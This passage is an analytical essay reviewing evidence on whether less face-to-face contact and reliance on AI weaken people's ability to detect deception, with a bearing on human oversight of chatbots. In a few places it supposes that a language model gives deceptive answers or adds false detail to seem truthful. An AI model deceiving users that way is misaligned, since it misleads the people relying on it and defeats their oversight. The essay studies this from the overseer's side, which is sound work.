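Verbal content is the easiest cue to teach of those a judge can pick up from a statement alone. The idea is that people who remember an event can report many details, whereas liars have to invent details, remember them and worry that somebody will check.

A long course can produce a sizeable improvement. Wojciechowski, Gräns and Lidén (2018), in *A true denial or a false confession?*, gave 26 Swedish law students 20 hours of instruction in a method of statement analysis and compared them with 13 untrained students. Both groups read transcripts of real police interrogations from cases where overwhelming independent evidence showed whether the suspect had told the truth. Accuracy was 59% without training and 70% with it. The trained students recognised far more true statements (78% against 53%) but slightly fewer false ones (61% against 65%).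 Some of this difference reflects a greater tendency to believe statements, though discrimination (d′) was also higher with training, at about 1.04 against 0.48. These results need caution because 26 students with eight transcripts each should have produced 208 verdicts, but the paper reports 357.

A far simpler method, rating only how detailed or verifiable an account is, may work almost as well. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, ran nine studies in which people judged true and false accounts of recent activities. In the first four, participants who rated truthfulness however they liked could not separate lies from truths. Others rated only detail or verifiability and were not told that some accounts were lies, and their ratings clearly separated the two. In another study, four interviewers scored 44 people for detail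 on a scale from 0 to 10 and believed anyone who scored six or more. They correctly classified 91% of the truth-tellers and 67% of the liars, an overall accuracy of 79%.

These participants had taken no course and done no practice. They could evidently already tell how detailed an account was, but did badly without instruction because they didn't rely on that detail. If poor lie detection is partly a failure to use an existing ability, a short instruction can correct that failure, and years without practice need not be disastrous.

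The method will probably work less well elsewhere, because Verschuere and colleagues used statements in which detail was an unusually good cue. Trained coders had found that truthful accounts contained more verifiable details than deceptive ones in one set, by 0.69 standard deviations, and more details in another, by 0.96. A judge who relied perfectly on detail would be right about 68% of the time if the difference were 0.96, compared with 56% if it were 0.30, the average across earlier research.

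The advantage of using a single cue has also shrunk on retesting. In the last of the nine studies, people who used detail alone were right 66.4% of the time, compared with 59.1% for people who considered detail and three other cues. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated the comparison with 549 people and found 67% against 64.2%. Without an explicit rule for turning detail into a verdict, people who used detail alone were right 62.4% of the time, slightly less often than those who used several cues. The claim that one cue beats several is therefore shaky. It is more useful to know that every group scored well above 54%, though the replication had no unguided group for comparison.

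A single statement is also hard to judge without others to compare it with. Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, liken this to deciding whether one piece of string is long. Participants in an experiment see many statements and can work out what counts as detailed in that set, but a police officer with one suspect cannot. Brennen and Magnussen suggest counting only each participant's first verdict, which would probably lower the measured accuracy.

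These methods can also perform respectably on average but be unreliable in individual cases. Criteria-based content analysis, the most widely used method of this kind, scores a statement on features such as unexpected complications and admitted gaps in memory. Even on a favourable estimate of its accuracy, a threshold that catches 95% of lies would also reject 75% of true statements, and one that rejects only 1% of true statements would catch fewer than 9% of lies.

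Verschuere and colleagues acknowledge that their participants lied on instruction, and that the rule of judging honesty by detail suits accounts of past events from people who are willing and able to give specifics. Liars who know the rule can add detail. A language model can presumably add it as easily to a false account as to a true one, since it has no memory of the event in either case. This is another reason to doubt that a skill learned on people will work on models.

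### Asking better questions

A judge who can talk to the speaker can try to make lying harder instead of waiting for signs of it. The approach assumes that liars already have more to think about than truth-tellers, so extra mental demands will trouble them more. According to *An evaluation of cognitive lie detection training*, trainers who use this approach teach investigators techniques such as asking for a story in reverse order. Investigators may also ask questions the speaker could not have prepared for, or encourage the speaker to say more.

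Estimates of how well training works vary widely. Brennen and Magnussen cite a meta-analysis in which training raised accuracy to 75% in the best-controlled studies, but they add that the research shows signs of publication bias and has serious design problems. Verschuere and colleagues cite an estimate of 60%, which falls to 55% after a correction for publication bias. In one experiment, experienced American police officers went from barely above chance to about 90% accuracy after eight hours of training in a related method. However, much of the evidence for that method comes from a single laboratory, and such a large gain needs to be reproduced by others before anyone relies on it.

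Another approach, the strategic use of evidence, depends on facts the interviewer already has. Suppose a camera recorded a suspect entering a shop from which a wallet later disappeared. If the interviewer begins with the recording, a guilty suspect can say that she went in to buy a birthday card. Instead, the interviewer asks for a free account of the afternoon, then asks which shops she visited, and only then reveals the recording, a little at a time. An innocent suspect has no particular reason to leave out the shop, but a guilty one may deny having been there and then have to change her story.

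Brennen and Magnussen consider this by far the most promising method that relies on human judgement. Two meta-analyses found effects of 1.06 and 1.72 standard deviations, several times the average effect of training. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because training studies measure how often judges are right, whereas these figures largely reflect the difference between guilty and innocent suspects in how much they contradict the evidence. Innocent people also contradict evidence when they forget or misunderstand, so a contradiction is a reason to investigate further but doesn't prove a lie. There are few studies, and most used staged crimes.

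An interviewer can learn the order of questions in an afternoon. But the method tests speakers by checking their answers against what the interviewer already knows about the case, so it doesn't work without independent evidence, such as a recording.

### Knowing enough to check

Junger and colleagues surveyed 2,864 people in the Netherlands in early 2021, and 958 of them described an attempted fraud that had failed. The researchers could classify 934 of these accounts, many of which gave more than one reason why the fraud failed. In 69%, people mentioned knowledge of fraud, such as knowing that a bank never asks for details by text message or having seen the trick on the news. Another 28% noticed a factual mistake, such as a bill for something they had not ordered, and 26% felt a general distrust. Only about 8% looked for more information, and only 15 people (1.6%) said they had learned from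 an earlier bad experience.

That last figure is striking for premise 1, but it probably understates the value of experience. The researchers recorded experience only when people mentioned it, and some of those who simply "knew" may have learned from experience. Still, people can get much of this knowledge second-hand, for example by reading in a newspaper how a fake tax demand works.

People who cited some form of knowledge were also less likely to have been victims, by a factor of 0.43, while every other strategy was associated with a higher risk. People who recognise a fraud at once have no need to check, so those who check have probably met a more convincing one, and their higher risk doesn't show that checking is dangerous. Victims also answered a different question, about what could have prevented their loss. The researchers counted answers such as "clearly phishing" as knowledge, although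 such an answer may show only that the person recognised the fraud, not how.

Junger and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of training against online deception in which some methods had effects of one standard deviation or more, about three times the average for ordinary lie-detection training. Online frauds follow scripts that a trainer can describe. But such knowledge goes out of date. Junger and colleagues note that spelling mistakes have become a less useful warning sign as fraudsters' writing has improved. The knowledge also doesn't carry over well from one subject to another. A nurse may immediately spot a false claim about a drug dose but miss one in a contract.

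Premise 1 is therefore only partly true. People get only slightly better at reading a speaker's manner, whether or not they practise. The most teachable skills are judging the detail in an account and asking questions in a sensible order, and people can learn the basics in anything from a minute to a few days. A decline in these skills would matter less than the argument implies, because a short course could reverse it. Nobody knows how often people would need to repeat the course, since the studies in Hauch and colleagues' collection mostly show short-term gains.

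Checking a claim against evidence is the most powerful of these abilities. It is also the hardest to teach as a general skill, because it depends on knowing the subject or knowing where to look. People build up that knowledge over years of work, reading and conversation, and most of it is unrelated to deception.

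## Whether less face-to-face contact weakens the skill

According to Premise 2, reliance on AI and reduced face-to-face contact both weaken people's skill at detecting deception. The claim about contact holds only if four things are true: people meet in person less, meeting less makes them worse at reading expressions and tone of voice, this in turn makes them worse at detecting lies, and the kind of lie detection they lose is one they would use on text from a machine. People are certainly meeting less, but it is unclear whether this makes them worse at reading others, and the evidence on the last two steps mostly counts against the argument.

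### How much less people meet

Each year, thousands of people aged 15 and over tell the American Time Use Survey what they did the previous day. In 2025 they spent an average of 35 minutes socialising, down from 41 in 2015, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026). The share who socialised at all on a given day fell from 38% to 30%. Pandey (2026), in *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing*, reports that the average fell from 45 minutes to 35 over 20 years, and from an hour to 35 minutes among people aged 15 to 24.

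The table below compares age groups. The 2014 column combines weekday and weekend averages from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2015), counting weekends and holidays as 30% of days. The last column comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Waking hours spent alone or with others, by selected characteristics*.

| Age | Minutes socialising a day, 2014 | Minutes socialising a day, 2025 | Waking hours alone a day, 2025 |
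|---|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | 47 | 38 | 5.2 |
| 20–24 | 55 | 31 | 5.5 |
| 25–34 | 47 | 35 | 6.4 |
| 35–44 | 39 | 35 | 6.1 |
| 45–54 | 40 | 34 | 6.9 |
| 55–64 | 35 | 40 | 7.6 |
| 65–74 | 44 | 33 | 8.1 |
| 75 and over | 42 | 34 | 8.3 |
| Everyone | 43 | 35 | 6.8 |

People in their early twenties lost the most time, and those aged 55 to 64 apparently lost none. Figures for one age group in one year are noisy, because only about 6,100 people took part in 2025 and a government shutdown left a six-week gap in the autumn. Not every measure has worsened steadily. Teenagers aged 15 to 19 spent 5.8 waking hours a day alone in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, more than in 2025.

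These minutes understate how much people see of each other, since the survey counts only a person's main activity and records a conversation over dinner as eating. In 2025 people still spent more than seven waking hours a day with somebody else present. Atalay (2024), in *A twenty-first century of solitude?*, therefore looked at who people were with. Excluding work, sleep and grooming, which leaves about 11 hours a day, adults spent 43.5% of their time alone in 2003, 48.7% in 2019 and 49.7% in 2022. The share spent with people from outside their household fell from 21.9% to 14.3%, a loss of about 50 minutes a day. Smaller households and an ageing population explain only part of the increase in time alone.

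Atalay also cites a 2015 analysis of a different American survey, which found no trend in how often people spent an evening with friends, neighbours or relatives. But time diaries are more detailed than answers to a question about typical evenings. Jeffrey Hall, who studies friendship and social media, found a steady decline in face-to-face contact in Britain and Australia as well as the United States, and it began well before social media, according to the University of Kansas' *In-person socialization down, but social media isn't to blame, researcher says* (2022). Hall and Liu's *Social media use, social displacement, and well-being* (2022) finds very little causal evidence that social media takes time away from meeting people. AI can't have started the decline either, since nearly all of the change Atalay measured came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

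### Does less contact make people worse at reading others?

Psychologists use the term "nonverbal decoding" for working out what people feel or intend from their faces, voices and movements. It is related to deception detection, but someone can recognise that a speaker is afraid without knowing whether the speaker is lying.

Ruben, Stosic and colleagues (2021), in *Is Technology Enhancing or Hindering Interpersonal Communication?*, tested whether time on a phone reduces practice by replacing time with people, or adds practice by putting shy or distant people in touch with others. The participants were students at the University of Maine, 410 in the first study and 190 in the second. They took one test with 24 photographs of faces showing happiness, anger, sadness or fear, and another with 41 short videos of role-played scenes at work. For one question in the video test, they had to identify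 the team leader among six people entering a room.

In both studies, total screen time was unrelated to scores on either test. The measure was good because students copied the figure from their iPhones and uploaded a screenshot as proof. But only 263 students in the first study supplied it, too few to reliably detect a correlation weaker than about 0.17.

How students used their phones did correlate with their scores on the workplace test. Self-described active users, who posted often, did worse, with correlations of −0.17 in the first study and −0.16 in the second. Self-described passive users, who mainly scrolled through other people's posts, did better (0.14 and 0.27). Active users nevertheless rated their own ability to read people more highly. The correlations with test scores are weak, each accounting for 2% to 7% of the variation between students. Ruben and colleagues had not predicted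 the pattern, and ran the second study to see whether it would recur.

They explain this by saying that passive users get practice by looking at other people. If so, people can get some of this practice without meeting anyone, which is a problem for the argument that less face-to-face contact weakens the skill. Ruben and colleagues also consider it highly plausible that the cause runs the other way, because people who are good at reading others may enjoy watching them more. The study also measured phone use, not face-to-face contact, and a student who scrolls for five hours a day may still share a room and eat every meal with others.

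A study of a school camp came closer to testing the effect of face-to-face contact. In *Five days at outdoor education camp without screens improves preteen skills*, Uhls, Michikyan and colleagues (2014) followed 51 Californian children, mostly aged 11 or 12, who spent five days hiking and building shelters without phones, televisions or computers. They compared them with 54 children from the same school who had an ordinary week of lessons.

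| Test | Camp, Monday | Camp, Friday | School, Monday | School, Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on 48 photographs of faces | 14.0 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 9.8 |
| Score for naming emotions in silent videos | 26% | 31% | 28% | 28% |

The campers improved more on both tests, and Uhls and colleagues think face-to-face time was probably the reason. They acknowledge that they can't separate its effect from those of being in nature or going without screens. Jarrett (2014), in *Did a five-day camp without digital devices really boost children’s interpersonal skills?*, adds that the researchers did not assign children to the groups at random, and that the campers began behind and merely caught up. On the photographs, the campers reduced their errors by 2.2 more than the other group did, but they had started with 1.8 more errors. The campers took the first test as soon as they got off the bus, and Jarrett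 suggests they may have been too excited to concentrate.

Even if the camp caused the improvement, the result would not support premise 3 well, because the premise concerns a lasting loss and these children would have regained in five days any skill they had lost through their usual habits. Nobody retested them later to see whether the gain lasted.

A one-off survey like Ruben and colleagues' can show only correlation. To find out whether face-to-face contact affects decoding, researchers would need to randomly assign people to different amounts of it. Ruben and colleagues propose similar experiments with phones, in which participants get different daily limits on screen time or have to read other people's posts without posting. They also suggest following adolescents with and without phones over time. That could show whether the phone or the difference in skill came first, but families who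 withhold phones differ from others in many ways.

Americans spent 2.9 waking hours a day with people from outside their household in the last eight months of 2020, down from 4.4 in the same months of 2019, before the pandemic, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Testing the same people's ability to decode expressions in 2019 and again in 2021 would provide useful evidence of whether reduced contact weakens the skill, though illness, worry and closed schools could also have affected the scores. Experiments with masks measure how much information a mask hides, not whether people lose the skill by living among masked faces. In *Surgical face masks do not impair the decoding of facial expressions*, both younger and older adults were worse at recognising negative emotions when a mask covered part of the face.

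Comparisons between generations are also hard to interpret, because they can't separate the effects of growing old from those of being born earlier. People in their seventies grew up without smartphones, but they now spend more time alone than younger adults do. In *Age-related differences in facial emotion recognition across adulthood*, they read faces at least as well as people in their thirties. However, *The Effects of Separate Facial Areas on Emotion Recognition* cites two meta-analyses in which older adults were worse at recognising anger, fear and sadness. One of them found a much smaller difference with videos than with still pictures. To detect a decline over time, researchers would have to give the same test to 20-year-olds in different decades.

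Young adults have lost the most face-to-face contact, so any harm may be mostly that people never fully learn the skill. That would differ from deskilling, in which people lose a skill they once had, so refresher training would not be the obvious remedy.

### Whether reading faces helps people detect lies

If people have become worse at reading expressions and tone, one way to estimate how much this weakens their ability to detect deception is to test people on transcripts. A transcript conveys neither expressions nor tone, so it roughly simulates a total loss of the ability to read them.

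*Detecting deception across media and cultures* (George, 2018) describes an experiment that compared how well people detect deception in different media. Students in the United States, Spain and India exaggerated their achievements on a scholarship application and then answered questions about it in a recorded interview. Judges from the same countries assessed segments as video with sound, sound alone, silent video or text. They did equally well with all of these except silent video, where they did worse. Bond and DePaulo's pooled results show much the same pattern.

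George also found that judges could detect deception by speakers whose language they did not understand. They can hardly have relied on the words, so voice and manner must sometimes reveal deception. But judges who understand the words seem to gain little from voice and manner.

Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, expected people to judge truthfulness least accurately from video, because video draws attention to useless cues such as fidgeting. Each of the 246 participants judged eight accounts of bad experiences, such as accidents or crimes, of which four were true and four invented.

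| Format | Truths judged correctly | Lies judged correctly | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video with sound | 58.2% | 36.6% | 47.4% |
| Sound only | 60.7% | 39.3% | 50.0% |
| Transcript | 58.8% | 39.5% | 49.1% |

The format made no significant difference, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The judges were no better than chance in any format, so not seeing the speaker's face could hardly have made them worse at detecting lies.

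Earlier comparisons had mixed results. Bogaard and colleagues cite one in which people did worst with video and sound, and another in which people did better with sound alone than with video, particularly when the speaker had really done something wrong. Two others found no significant difference between video and transcript, including one that used high-stakes emotional lies. None of these studies found that people did better when they could see the speaker as well as hear or read the words.

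In the training experiments by Jordan and colleagues and by Stanley and Webster, people who studied facial cues got no better at detecting lies. This also suggests that reading faces matters little, so a decline in that ability should do little harm.

The comparison with transcripts has two weaknesses. People who watch a face can be misled by misreading it, a risk that readers of a transcript don't face, so losing part of the ability might do more damage than losing all of it. These experiments also mostly involve strangers. People may notice when a friend or colleague doesn't sound like himself, but only if they know how he normally sounds. Less contact could well weaken that knowledge, but it is of little use for judging a chatbot.

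### What text from a model leaves out

Ruben and colleagues note that emails, text messages and social media posts can leave out cues such as tone of voice, facial expression, gaze, posture, gestures and touch. A typed conversation between two people still offers a few substitutes, such as a long pause before an answer, which can be informative because the other person has feelings and may fail to hide them. According to George, liars trying to control what they say give themselves away through nervousness, gestures and body language.

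A language model has no face or body that could show signs of deception. The user sees only its text. A slow reply may mean that the question needed a lot of computation or that the servers were busy. An apology or a cheerful emoji is also output, and a model can add it to a false answer as easily as to a true one.

Some models can also speak, but software generates the pitch and rhythm of their voices, so whether a voice wavers is not evidence of strain or a clear conscience. People who rely on tone to judge others might even be easier to mislead with a synthetic voice, although none of the experiments above tested this.

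The user can judge only the content of the answer, including whether it is plausible, agrees with earlier answers and fits the available evidence. A person who had lost all ability to read faces could still do this.

### Has anyone measured a decline?

The most direct way to test premise 3 would be to show the same recorded statements to similar groups of people every few years and see whether accuracy falls. Bond and DePaulo instead pooled separate studies, which used different speakers and different lies. George tested accuracy at only one time, as did Bogaard and colleagues. None of this research can show whether people's ability to detect lies has fallen.

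Bond and DePaulo found 54% accuracy in research up to 2005, and Bogaard and colleagues found 49% using data from 2023, but this difference may not reflect a decline in skill. Lucky or unlucky guessing is unlikely to explain the five-percentage-point gap, since the newer study included nearly 2,000 verdicts. But accuracy also depends on the speakers. Bogaard and colleagues used only 14, and another 14 might have been easier to judge. Results also varied enough between the older studies that 49% would have been unremarkable even before smartphones.

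A proper series of tests would therefore have to reuse the same statements. That is hard with video, because clothes and manners of speech go out of date and might affect how people judge the speakers. Transcripts would date less, and they would also test the ability that matters more for chatbots, which is judging honesty from words alone.

### What people may learn from meeting others

The argument that less face-to-face contact weakens the skill is better when it relies little on reading faces. Meeting people may teach us what they want, when to be suspicious and which questions to ask.

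Someone who has worked in a busy office for ten years might have heard a colleague promise a report by Friday, asked to see a draft, noticed that he changed the subject, and found out from somebody else that he hadn't started it. She would have learned, without having to read his expression, that people make promises to escape an awkward conversation and that asking for a draft is a good test. If she now works at home and sees few people outside her family, she may have fewer such lessons.

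This version avoids most of the objections above. It doesn't rely on nonverbal cues, which are faint, and what she learned would be as useful with a transcript as in a meeting. She could apply some of it to a chatbot by asking for a source or repeating a question in different words. This version also concerns the kind of reasoning people used in Zheng and colleagues' card game, and that reasoning has room to decline. Bogaard and colleagues cite research in which better lie detectors relied more on what people said than on how they behaved. Atalay's figures are also more troubling on this version, because people have mainly lost time with those outside their household, who are more likely to have conflicting interests.

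People don't have to meet to encounter lies, however. In The Conversation's *Are people lying more with social media and smartphones?*, the communication researcher David Markowitz describes a study in which he asked 250 people to record their conversations for a week and note which ones included a lie. Lies were most common in phone and video calls and least common in email, but the differences were small, and the rate of lying varied more between individuals than between media. A conversation that moves online is therefore about as likely to include a lie as before. Written conversations also leave a record, which makes it easier to catch someone in a contradiction.

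But Markowitz's results concern lying per conversation, and people may be having fewer conversations. Atalay found that time alone rose substantially even after accounting for online socialising, and that people spent more of their free time at home, mostly watching television. Some of the lost contact has probably not been replaced by conversation of any kind.

People also learn little from exposure to lies without feedback, which police officers, for example, seldom get. The office worker learned something because she found out about the report. So the better version of the argument needs evidence that people get this kind of feedback more often in person than online, and that those who get less of it become worse at detecting lies.

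To test whether less face-to-face contact makes people worse at detecting deception, researchers could vary how much time participants spend with others outside their household, then have them question a speaker who has a reason to lie. Tests that use photographs of faces can't provide this evidence. If the interviews were by text, any difference between the groups would come from what they asked and how they weighed the answers.

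## Whether relying on AI weakens independent judgement

The other half of premise 2 is that relying on AI deprives people of practice. Researchers have tested this in randomised experiments. In several of them, people who had used AI did worse than others once they lost access to it. But none of the experiments showed a lasting loss of a skill people already had, and none measured deception detection.

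### Four kinds of harm

Cognitive offloading is often harmless. Someone who writes down a shopping list may remember less of it but still buy everything on it. Offloading can also cause harm in at least four ways, which people often confuse. Suppose an accountant uses a chatbot to look for forged invoices.

| Outcome | Example | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | After years with the chatbot, she can no longer spot forgeries that she would once have caught | Regular practice without it |
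| Never acquiring the skill | Her trainee has always had the chatbot and never learned what a forgery looks like | Teaching |
| A temporary drop in effort | When the chatbot is down, she skims the invoices and gives up early, though she could still do the work | Rest, or a reason to try |
| Misplaced trust | She accepts the chatbot's wrong verdict because she thinks it more reliable than it is | Better information about its errors |

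Automation bias produces the last of these, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. Automation bias can also lead to deskilling. According to *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, each act of delegation may be reasonable, but together they weaken the skill. The paper describes deskilling as the easiest failure to notice, because earlier assessments show that the person was once competent. That may be true of doctors, but hardly anyone has a record of how well they used to detect lies.

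The distinction matters for oversight because a person must examine a deceptive answer before she can recognise the problem, so oversight can deteriorate badly without any deskilling. Suppose the accountant examines 40% of the chatbot's answers and recognises 60% of the deceptive ones she examines. She catches 24% of the deceptive answers (0.40 × 0.60). If her skill declines so that she recognises only 50%, she catches 20%. If her skill stays the same but she examines half as many answers, she catches 12%.

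### How to tell a lost skill from a missing tool

People usually do worse when they lose a useful tool, which doesn't show that the tool has harmed them. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, therefore separates two quantities. The "tool-removal cost" is the difference between how well people do with the tool and without it at the same moment. The "epistemic transfer effect" compares what different kinds of earlier practice have left behind:

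transfer effect = later unaided score after practice with AI − later unaided score after some other activity

Both groups must judge claims they have not seen before, after a delay, and without AI. Otherwise the test may measure memory of particular answers or an effect that lasts only minutes.

In a hypothetical study, people spend a month checking claims with AI. A few weeks later, they judge 85% of new claims correctly with the AI and 62% without it, a drop of 23 points when the tool is removed. A second group, who practised without AI, score 68%, and a third, who did something unrelated, score 62%. The transfer effect is −6 points compared with unaided practice and zero compared with no practice. The AI users missed a chance to improve but apparently lost no skill. To show that they had become worse, researchers would also need a comparable test from before the month began.

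### Four weeks of judging news with GPT-4o

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a test of deception detection. In it, 67 British and American adults judged whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fabricated. In sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4, they first judged four items alone, two real and two fabricated. They then discussed the same four with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that had access to web search results and was instructed to persuade them of the right answer. Finally, they judged new items alone.

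GPT-4o raised participants' accuracy on the items they discussed with it by an average of 21.3 percentage points. Their accuracy on the new items that followed was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. It fell by about 13 points every two weeks on fabricated items and barely changed on real ones.

This pattern suggests that participants became less able to tell real news from fabricated news, not just more inclined to believe everything. If they had only become more credulous, they would have accepted more real items as well as more fabricated ones. But the estimate for real items is compatible with anything from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 9 over the four weeks, so greater credulity could still explain part of the result.

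The first four items in each session are a better guide to lasting loss, because participants judged them about two weeks after their last discussion with GPT-4o. Accuracy on these items was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. It had been slightly higher in week 2. The experiment therefore neither establishes a lasting loss nor rules out a large one. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that short-term dependence or fatigue may explain part of the steeper fall after using the AI, and that people seemed to recover somewhat between sessions. Their conclusion that such systems undermine "long-term independent judgment" goes further than these results support.

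The most serious weakness is that every participant used the AI. People who judged news for a month without it might have become just as bored and careless. The final items came near the end of a 40-minute session, after as many as 36 exchanges with GPT-4o, and participants had no financial reason to try harder on them because they were paid $8 a session. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they needed a group without AI. Nobody can say how much of the 15.3-point fall the AI caused until the experiment is run with such a group.

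The test was also small. Each person judged only two new fabricated items per session, a total of 134 verdicts per session, and the experiment used 49 news items, so a few unusually convincing fakes in week 4 could have lowered the average. Rani and colleagues report 1,512 ratings at each stage, although 67 people judging four items in each of three sessions would produce 804 in total. Of the 105 people they recruited, 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks. These losses can't explain the fall, since the analysis covers the same 67 people throughout, but people who complete a month-long study may not be typical.

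Participants' own accounts are hard to interpret. Rani and colleagues classify 18 participants as having started out sceptical and come to believe that the AI was teaching them. Another said they had been "fairly passive in this process". The paper quotes that person as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence, so its categories are evidently loose. Participants whose conversations included guiding questions did somewhat better on fabricated items afterwards (a correlation of 0.29), but the researchers examined many conversational strategies, so this result could easily be due to chance.

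Even a flawless version of the study would have tested how well people recognise fabricated news, not how well they detect deception. It also could not have shown misplaced trust in GPT-4o. Rani and colleagues removed the six items that the model had misclassified, so participants who always believed it would have been right every time.

### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension, that did include groups without AI. Participants with AI could get answers from GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, while they worked through a series of problems, then worked on three more without it. The others worked alone throughout. The table shows how both groups did on the last three problems.

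| Trial | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The second trial is better evidence on fractions. In the first, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with AI could reach three by copying its answers. The second trial instead used a test taken before anyone had AI, and the gap was 6 points, down from 17 in the first.

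Extra skipping could account for about half of the gap in all three trials, although the difference in skipping in the second trial was small enough to be due to chance. Participants knew that they wouldn't be penalized for wrong answers and that their pay didn't depend on being right, so those who skipped were choosing not to try. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder by comparison.

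These results do not show deskilling. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, which is too short for people to forget how to subtract fractions through disuse. Participants without AI had also just practised on up to 12 similar problems, so part of the gap may come from learning that the AI users missed. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, and say they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

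How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the second trial, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems. The 27% who had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. This comparison is weaker than the main one because people chose how to use the assistant, but the groups had done about equally well beforehand. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles and a simulated assistant. People asked for help more when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help ended, though they may have asked because they found the puzzles harder.

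### Never learning in the first place

Oversight often depends on knowing the subject, so AI could weaken oversight by keeping people from learning it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with 52 software developers, who had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using an unfamiliar programming library. A randomly chosen half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

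The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The developers with AI were not significantly faster either. The gap was widest on debugging, which is working out when code is wrong and why. This is a serious result for oversight, because a developer who can't follow the code has little chance of noticing that a model has misdescribed it. Still, the quiz measured understanding of code, not detection of dishonesty, and all the developers were new to the library, so none had lost a skill.

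*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite in a trial in which 211 undergraduates spent up to 35 minutes studying an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and writing an essay about it. Those who could use AI, usually GPT-4o, scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. The first gain is modest, about a third of a question on a five-question test.

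Differences in instructions may explain much of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, whereas Shen and Tamkin told developers to finish as fast as possible. The participants and subject matter also differed, so this is only a guess. But within each trial, people who used AI to explain things generally did better afterwards than those who had it do the work. Shen and Tamkin's developers used AI in six ways. The groups whose approach kept them thinking had average quiz scores of 65% to 86%, while the other three groups averaged 24% to 39%. Each average comes from only a handful of people.

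Trattner summarises two larger studies of schoolchildren. In a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues, unrestricted help from GPT-4 improved pupils' maths practice but lowered their later unaided scores, while a version designed to tutor them largely avoided this harm. Strömberg and colleagues (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months and estimated that adopting AI raised homework scores and lowered closed-book exam scores. They did not assign AI at random, so their estimate depends on assumptions about how adopters and non-adopters would have progressed without it. The study is still some of the best available evidence on the effects of months of ordinary use.

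A review, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), likewise concludes that the effects on unaided ability range from clearly negative to clearly positive. The results seem to depend on whether the person or the AI does the thinking, but no trial in the review had randomly assigned that division of work. Experiments that vary the form of help come close to doing so. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), people learned more when an AI gave an explanation and left the decision to them than when they received minimal feedback on their answers, and a replication with 270 people found the same. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), feedback that prompted people to reflect on their use of an AI assistant brought their unaided performance close to, but not above, that of people who had never had the assistant.

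### Doctors who work with AI and then without it

None of these experiments could detect deskilling in the strict sense, which requires experts who already have a skill and then go long enough without using it. The best-known attempt concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel through a camera and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after.

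*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before exposure to AI and 22.4% of 648 after. Allowing for chance, the fall was between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. But the comparison was not randomised, so changes in patients or seasons could have contributed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports further criticisms that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking, and that two related measures of detection did not fall significantly. HMP Global Learning Network quotes Budzyń and colleagues' cautious conclusion that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection, which suggested to them an effect on doctors' "behaviour".

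A more direct test of lasting loss of skill is to remove the AI and keep measuring performance. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, with 13 Norwegian doctors and 5,013 procedures. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
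|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before having it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that when the Polish doctors did worse without AI, they were still using it in other procedures, so the effect may fade once AI is removed completely. That would make it a change in habits or attention more than a loss of skill.

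The two studies conflict less than they appear to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the margin of error includes a reduction of up to 24% in the odds of finding a growth. That would lower a detection rate of 28.3% to about 23%, which is close to the Polish result. The experienced doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

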